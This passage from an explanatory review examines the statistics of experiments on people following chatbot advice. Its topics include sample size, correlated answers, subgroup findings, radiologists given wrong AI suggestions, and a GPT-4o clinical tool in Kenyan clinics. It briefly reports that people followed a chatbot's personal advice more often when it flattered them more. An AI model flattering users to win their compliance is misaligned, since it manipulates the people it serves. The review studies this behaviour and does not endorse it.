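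They estimated that personal information made the chatbot 0.43 points more persuasive, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. This is a change in average agreement on a 100-point scale, so it isn't comparable with the 4.1 points in the personal-advice trial. The standard error is about 0.11 points. With only 1,950 participants, as in the personal-advice trial, the standard error would have been about 0.7 points, and the experiment would have had less than a 10% chance of finding the effect.

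This precision comes partly from sample size and partly from adjusting for people's initial views, which removes much of the variation between them. If ratings before and after a conversation have a correlation of 0.8, for example, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance (0.8²), and the experiment needs only about a third as many people. Experiments on overreliance can adjust for participants' first answers in the same way.

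Such a large sample also allows many comparisons at once. Hackenburg and colleagues still had thousands of conversations for each set of instructions, so they could estimate the difference between the most successful set and a basic request to be persuasive to within about half a point either way.

At this level of precision, small flaws matter. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a condition, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. If the people who leave one group are the hardest to persuade, their absence could create a difference of a few tenths of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses assuming that the people who left hadn't changed their minds, and the main results held.

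### Several answers from one person

If 1,000 people each answer six questions, researchers have 6,000 answers but less information than 6,000 people would provide. Someone who follows the chatbot on one question will probably follow it on the next. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.3, then

effective number of answers = 6,000 / (1 + (6 − 1) × 0.3) = 2,400

Asking each participant more questions soon adds little. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 participants answering 20 questions each provide as much information as about 3,000 independent answers, and no number of questions can raise that above 1,000 / 0.3, or about 3,300. With six questions each, treating all 6,000 answers as independent would make the standard error too small. When there was no effect, the test would give a significant result about 21% of the time instead of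 5%.

The correlation between one person's answers depends on what researchers measure. In Study 3 by Marcoccia and colleagues, about 211 people in each condition answered six film questions. If their answers had been independent, the standard error for the effect of money on saying "I don't know" would have been about 1.9 points for people without AI. The paper reports 3.9, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.6. The same calculation for correct answers gives a correlation of only about 0.1. Some people decline to answer far more readily than others, but someone who remembers the colour of a team's uniform is only slightly more likely to remember a character's hairstyle. One person's six answers were therefore worth about 1.4 independent answers when the outcome was saying "I don't know" and about 4 when it was being correct.

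All this applies when each person sees only one version of a chatbot. If everyone sees both, researchers can compare people with themselves, and the correlation between a person's answers increases precision instead of reducing it. With six questions per person and a correlation of 0.3, showing both versions to 1,000 people gives about the same precision as showing one version each to 3,600, provided the effect is similar for everyone. But seeing one version can change how people respond to the other. In the experiment on first-person hedges, for example, seeing hedges on some answers may have made people more careful about the rest.

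### Few questions, few models

Adding participants can't make up for using too few questions. Suppose an AI's wrong advice reduces accuracy by 20 percentage points on average, but the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points. Researchers who choose six questions at random may pick ones with unusually large or small effects. This variation alone gives the estimated average effect a standard error of 10 / √6, or about 4 points, even with a million participants.

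The uncertainty from the choice of people and the uncertainty from the choice of questions combine as squares:

total standard error = √(people² + questions²)

If variation among people contributes 2 points to the standard error and variation among questions contributes 4.1, the total is √(2² + 4.1²), or about 4.5 points. Ten times as many people would cut their contribution to 0.6 points but the total only to about 4.1. Sixty questions instead of six, with the same number of people, would cut the questions' contribution to 1.3 points and the total to 2.4. Under these assumptions, researchers would need about 200 questions to detect an average effect of two points, even with unlimited participants.

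This limit matters only for conclusions about questions outside the experiment. The five experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues measured the effect of AI on their six questions well, but with so few questions and this much variation, the margin of error for other questions would be about 10 points either way. A 30-point fall in "I don't know" answers would still be clear, but a change of a few points due to money would not.

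Hackenburg and colleagues used ten issues in the first set of conversations but 697 in most of the later ones. If an effect varied between issues by the same 10 points, the standard error would be 3.2 points with ten issues and 0.4 with 697.

The number of models can also limit what a study can detect. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether models trained with more computing power were more persuasive. Among models that companies had prepared for public use, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an increase of 0.32 points in persuasion, but the interval ran from −1.18 to 1.85. Thousands of people had talked to these models, but there were fewer than ten models, and their makers had trained them in different ways. The personal-advice trial used only GPT-4o, so it couldn't have shown how much its results depended on that model, no matter how many people took part.

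### Who takes part and what they report

A larger sample from the same source has the same bias. If members of an online panel follow wrong advice 60% of the time and the general public does so 50% of the time, a huge study of panel members will give a precise estimate of 60%. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because a treatment's effect may also differ in people who didn't take part.

The trials by Luettgau, Akbulut and Hackenburg and their colleagues all recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Luettgau and colleagues matched their sample broadly to the British census, but people who sign up for paid studies may still differ from others of the same age and education, for instance in how comfortable they are with software. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues used a narrower group of psychology students, 342 women and 74 men.

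Self-reports can also hide a real effect or create a false one. Suppose 40% of people follow a plain chatbot's advice and 44% follow a personalised one's, but in both groups half of those who didn't follow the advice say they did. The reported rates are then 70% and 72%. A larger sample helps in this case, but detecting the two-point difference takes more than three times as many people as detecting the original four-point one.

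A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if the treatment changes what people report. A chatbot that mentions someone's job and family might make its advice easier to remember, or make people more reluctant to admit that they ignored it. If that alone raised the share of people who said "yes" by four percentage points, a trial could reproduce the personalisation result even if nobody had followed more advice.

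Researchers can avoid this by recording what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers measured people's attitudes after a conversation with an AI and also asked whether they wanted to sign a petition. Participants could stop at any point while signing, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

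## Which people follow wrong advice more often

If some groups follow wrong advice more often than others, designers and teachers could focus on protecting those groups. A group might follow more wrong advice because it follows more advice of every kind, or because it is worse at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose younger people follow 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, while older people follow 80% and 50%. Discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is 30 percentage points for both groups, so the younger group just follows more advice overall. If younger people instead followed 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, their discrimination would be 20 points, making them worse than older people at telling the two apart.

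In the first case, telling younger people to trust the chatbot less could do harm. If the chatbot were right on 90% of two-option questions, younger people would answer 85% correctly and the older group 77%.

Nobody can randomly assign an age or a personality, so a difference between groups may come from something else that differs between them.

### Trust in AI

The warmth experiment by Yazan and colleagues is especially useful here because each of its 199 participants saw three right and three wrong answers. After each question, participants rated how familiar they were with the topic, how confident they were in their final answer and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. At the end, they rated their trust in chatbots and their knowledge of seven AI-related items, a measure the researchers call chatbot literacy.

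The table shows how the odds of following advice changed for each one-standard-deviation increase in a rating. A value of 2 means the odds doubled. The 95% intervals, in brackets, come from the published standard errors.

| Rating | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 (1.2 to 2.5) | 2.0 (1.4 to 3.0) |
| Familiarity with the topic | 1.4 (1.0 to 2.0) | 1.5 (1.1 to 2.1) |
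| Thinks the question is hard for the chatbot | 0.21 (0.14 to 0.33) | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.24) |
| Confidence in own final answer | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.5) | 0.7 (0.6 to 1.0) |
| Chatbot literacy | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.2) | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.2) |

People who trusted chatbots more followed more of both the right and the wrong advice. If someone followed the chatbot half the time, a person with one standard deviation more trust would follow about 63% of its right advice and 67% of its wrong advice. Those two increases are too similar to show that trusting people are worse at telling right advice from wrong. Trust also had no clear effect on accuracy across all six questions, because the gains from right advice and the losses from wrong advice roughly cancelled out. More trusting people would probably do better with a chatbot that is usually right.

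The direction of cause is uncertain, because agreeing with the chatbot six times might have led someone to report more trust at the end. The same problem affects the answers about difficulty, since a person who had already decided that the chatbot was wrong would naturally say that the question had been hard for it.

Participants who trusted chatbots more were also less likely to check answers on websites other than AI tools. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited such sites on every question, and 63 never did. Yazan and colleagues had predicted that attitudes would affect checking, but their description of the method doesn't mention preregistration. The number of these sites a person visited had no clear relation to accuracy, so there is no clear evidence that the trusting participants lost much by not looking.

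Shaw and Nave also found that people with more trust in AI surrendered to it more often, according to their abstract. The abstract doesn't give the size of this association or an uncertainty interval. The experiments were preregistered, but it's unclear from the abstract whether this analysis was. In the experiment on greenhouse gas figures, Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate.

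But scepticism was likely to raise accuracy in that experiment, because four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. Someone who rejected every suggestion without looking would have judged 57% of them correctly, compared with 43% for someone who accepted every one. Higher accuracy among sceptics therefore doesn't show that they were better at recognizing errors.

### Knowing about chatbots

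Chatbot literacy appears to help people when the chatbot is wrong. In those cases, one standard deviation more literacy multiplied the odds of a correct final answer by 1.5 (interval 1.1 to 2.1). When the chatbot was right, literacy made no clear difference.

The table above shows that people with more chatbot literacy weren't clearly less likely to follow the wrong answer, so the result for accuracy may not mean that they were better at telling right advice from wrong. Rejecting the wrong answer still left three options, and they may have been better at finding the right one, perhaps because they were better at searching. The result for accuracy may also be a chance finding, since it comes from one experiment and its p-value was 0.012.

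People who used chatbots more often tended to have higher AI literacy (a correlation of 0.41) and higher trust in chatbots (0.33). When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy rose with literacy and fell with trust. Regular users may know more about how chatbots fail but also expect them to fail less often, which may be why it is hard to say whether experience protects people.

### People who like to think, and people who are sure

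Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The usual questionnaire, which John Cacioppo and Richard Petty developed in the 1980s, asks people how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. A high score means that someone likes thinking, not that they are good at it. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. Psychologists often measure it with puzzles in which people complete a pattern.

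Shaw and Nave found more surrender among people with lower need for cognition and among those with lower fluid intelligence. Jones and colleagues also report that people with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best. They mention this in their introduction without an effect size or interval, and it was not one of the preregistered hypotheses of their four experiments.

The two papers' findings on need for cognition are consistent, but they may have measured different things. The chatbot in the experiments by Jones and colleagues argued for both right and wrong answers, so a person who resists persuasion in general will also reject right advice. Shaw and Nave counted surrender only when the chatbot was wrong.

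Surrender is an imperfect measure of differences between people because those with lower fluid intelligence would probably choose the tempting wrong answer more often even if the chatbot had no influence on them. To find out whether they are easier to mislead, researchers need to compare how much wrong advice lowers accuracy at each level of intelligence. If it lowered accuracy from 30% to 15% among low scorers and from 70% to 55% among high scorers, both groups would lose 15 points, although the low scorers would give the wrong answer far more often.

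A participant's confidence before seeing the advice is the best-supported predictor. The table shows how the odds of persuasion changed with each 10-point increase in confidence when the chatbot disagreed with the participant. The intervals come from the published test statistics.

| Experiment by Jones and colleagues | Odds of persuasion per 10 points of confidence |
| --- | --- |
| Experiment 1 | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.96) |
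| Experiment 2 | 0.76 (0.69 to 0.85) |
| Experiment 3 | 0.76 (0.69 to 0.83) |

In Experiments 2 and 3, the odds of switching fell by 24% for each 10-point increase in initial confidence. At that rate, the odds for someone who starts out 90% confident are about a third of the odds for someone who starts out 50% confident (0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33). The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, but the result also appeared in the fourth experiment.

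Part of this is that people who are guessing may give a different answer when asked again. Confidence also varies from question to question, so the result doesn't divide people into a confident group and a gullible one. Correct advice had a much larger advantage over wrong advice when people started out confident, so they were better at telling the two apart in those cases.

In the warmth experiment, people who said they were familiar with a topic followed more wrong advice about it. They may have known just enough for a wrong answer to sound plausible. They may also have felt familiar with the topic because they had just read the chatbot's explanation.

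### Age, education, religion and experience

The largest set of demographic results comes from the trial of personal advice by Luettgau and colleagues, with 2,302 UK residents. Among people who discussed a personal problem, three characteristics predicted who reported following the advice:

| Characteristic | Effect on the model's scale | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious believer | 0.49 | 0.27 to 0.71 |
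| Older | −0.08 | −0.16 to −0.01 |
| More experienced with chatbots | 0.09 | 0.002 to 0.18 |

Religious believers had about 1.6 times the odds of following advice that others had (interval 1.3 to 2.0), if the model's scale is the logarithm of the odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes. That would mean, for example, that 81% of believers and 72% of others followed the advice. The effects of age and experience were much smaller, and their intervals barely exclude zero. Education and gender had no clear effect.

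The researchers fitted many models with different combinations of predictors and took these figures from the best-fitting one. The results are therefore better used as hypotheses for later studies than as tests of earlier hypotheses.

Luettgau and colleagues suggest that believers, younger people and experienced users could be at higher risk if a chatbot gave harmful advice. That is possible, but the trial filtered out advice flagged as harmful, so it can show only who reported following more advice, not who could tell good advice from bad.

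The groups may also have received different advice. The researchers point out that people shape their own conversations, so some may raise problems with easier solutions or write in a way that makes the chatbot more flattering. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them more. Some groups may also be more willing to say they followed advice, whether or not they did.

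No other experiment in this area appears to have repeated the result on religion. The results on age and experience have little support either. Yazan and colleagues had participants aged 19 to 78 but left age and education out of their main models, partly because both were correlated with other characteristics. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, nearly everyone was a student in their early twenties, so age and education varied little.

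Researchers have paid even less attention to language. The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues was open only to Americans whose first language was English, and the personal-advice trial took place only in the UK. These experiments can't show whether people using a second language find a fluent wrong answer harder to question or are more used to checking what they read.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

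Experts should have an advantage over other users because they can compare the advice with what they know. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in an experiment that Sánchez describes in his review. They gave 27 radiologists a simulated AI that suggested a rating for each mammogram, without any conversation. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

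| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were less affected by wrong suggestions, without being generally suspicious of the AI. When the suggestion was right, they gave the right rating about as often as the others. They followed right suggestions 82.3% of the time and wrong ones at most 54.5% of the time, a difference of at least about 28 percentage points. The 54.5% is a maximum because it is their error rate when the suggestion was wrong, and radiologists could choose from several ratings, so some errors may not have matched the AI's suggestion. For the inexperienced group, the same calculation gives a difference of about zero.

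Still, over half of the very experienced group's ratings were wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez warns against applying these percentages to real screening, because the AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use and no patient depended on the ratings. The figures for each group are also imprecise, because the three groups had only 27 people in total.

Doctors may be following advice in general here, rather than deferring to machines in particular. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert.

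A more recent randomized trial tested chatbot advice with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could choose whether to consult the model. For one group, the model's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six written cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the group given unaltered suggestions.

Because the trial assigned the errors at random, they are the likely cause of the difference. Sánchez's summary doesn't give how large the difference was. The trial also doesn't show that the course failed to help, because every physician had taken it, and untrained physicians might have done much worse. To measure the benefit of training, researchers would have to randomize both the training and the errors, then check whether training reduced the harm from wrong advice without also making physicians reject right advice.

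A review of medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. It does not report how large the difference is, so it mainly supports the direction of the effect.

Doctors can also fail to use correct advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

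### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Experiments with written cases do not establish what clinicians do with real patients. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined records from 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics had added a button to their record system that sent the notes to GPT-4o and returned advice, which staff could follow or ignore. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors.

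A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of the consultations in which staff used the tool from July to September 2024. The panel judged that the advice included a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 of these consultations (7.8%, interval 6.5 to 9.3).

| What happened to the harmful recommendation | Consultations | Share (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final notes fully reflected it | 25 | 22% (15 to 30) |
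| Final notes partly reflected it | 42 | 37% (28 to 46) |
| Clinician did not act on it | 48 | 42% (33 to 51) |

Of the tool's 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared at least partly in the final notes. Later checks found no patients harmed as a result. Clinicians used the tool's advice to reduce a risk in their original notes in 118 consultations, which Agweyu and colleagues put at 22% of the cases where good advice was available. They conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

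The two percentages measure different things and aren't follow rates from an experiment, so the −36-point difference between them doesn't mean that clinicians' discrimination was far worse than random choice. The researchers counted helpful advice only when the clinician's own notes contained a risk, so following it meant changing the plan, whereas following harmful advice often required no change. When the researchers reviewed the 37 most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. That treatment would appear in the final notes even if the clinician had never read the advice.

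Clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool in 62% of all consultations. A general habit of leaving the notes alone would produce much the same pattern, with many harmful recommendations "adopted" and many helpful ones ignored.

Records like these can't show what the clinicians would have done without the tool. Staff also chose when to use it (in 47% of consultations) and may have used it more for difficult patients. Giving clinicians harmful advice at random would be unethical, but a trial could randomly assign who has the tool. Agweyu and colleagues say a controlled trial is under way in Kenya.

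The panel's judgments are another source of uncertainty. Many of the most serious cases were matters of clinical opinion, and one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37. The main results also don't compare experienced clinicians with inexperienced ones, so they provide little evidence about which clinicians are easiest to mislead.

### How twenty comparisons produce a false finding

A study that records people's age, education, religion, personality and habits can compare many groups. Suppose researchers make 20 comparisons, and there is no true difference in any of them. At the usual threshold, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives a false finding is

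1 − 0.95²⁰ = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

or 64%. Real comparisons overlap, because younger people may also be more experienced with chatbots, for example. The exact figure is then different, but a researcher who tests many groups and reports the one that stands out will still be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

In the Kenyan records, harmful advice reached the final notes for 13 of the 15 affected patients aged 40 to 59 (87%), but only 25 of the 56 aged 18 to 39 (45%). This difference shouldn't count as a finding unless it appears again in new records. A simple test of those two groups gives a p-value of about 0.004, but they are the two most different of the four age groups with any such cases, and a test of all four together gives a p-value of about 0.02. Agweyu and colleagues also break down more than ten other measures by age, and they make no claim about this difference.

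One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test by dividing the usual significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false finding to about 5%. A study then needs almost twice as many people to have the same chance of detecting a true difference of a given size, and comparisons between groups already require large samples.

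Several findings on people's characteristics would fail this stricter test. The p-values for the personal-advice trial are approximate because they were converted from its intervals.

| Finding | p-value | Below 0.0025? | Repeated? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting people follow more wrong advice (Yazan and colleagues) | Under 0.001 | Yes | Same direction in two other papers |
| Confident people are harder to persuade (Jones and colleagues, Experiment 1) | 0.002 | Yes | In three further experiments |
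| Religious believers follow more personal advice (Luettgau and colleagues) | Under 0.001 | Yes | No |
| People familiar with a topic follow more wrong advice (Yazan and colleagues) | 0.008 | No | No |
| People with more chatbot literacy are more accurate when the chatbot is wrong (Yazan and colleagues) | 0.012 | No | No |
| Younger people follow more personal advice (Luettgau and colleagues) | About 0.04 | No | No |
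| Experienced users follow more personal advice (Luettgau and colleagues) | About 0.05 | No | No |

The association with religion has a low p-value, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still come from differences in what believers discussed or how they answered the follow-up question. The effect of age missed the stricter threshold but may still be real, and a larger study could confirm it.

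A subgroup claim is more credible if the researchers named the group and the direction of the difference before seeing the data, and if they report every comparison they made. They also need to test the difference between the groups directly, instead of only checking whether the effect is significant within each group.

A study of overreliance should also give every participant both right and wrong advice, and measure the characteristic being tested before the advice can affect it. Trust in AI would be a good characteristic to test. Researchers could ask about it a week before the experiment and predict that people who trust AI more will follow more of both kinds of advice, but will be no better or worse at telling right advice from wrong. To support the prediction of no difference, they would need enough participants to rule out a difference large enough to matter.
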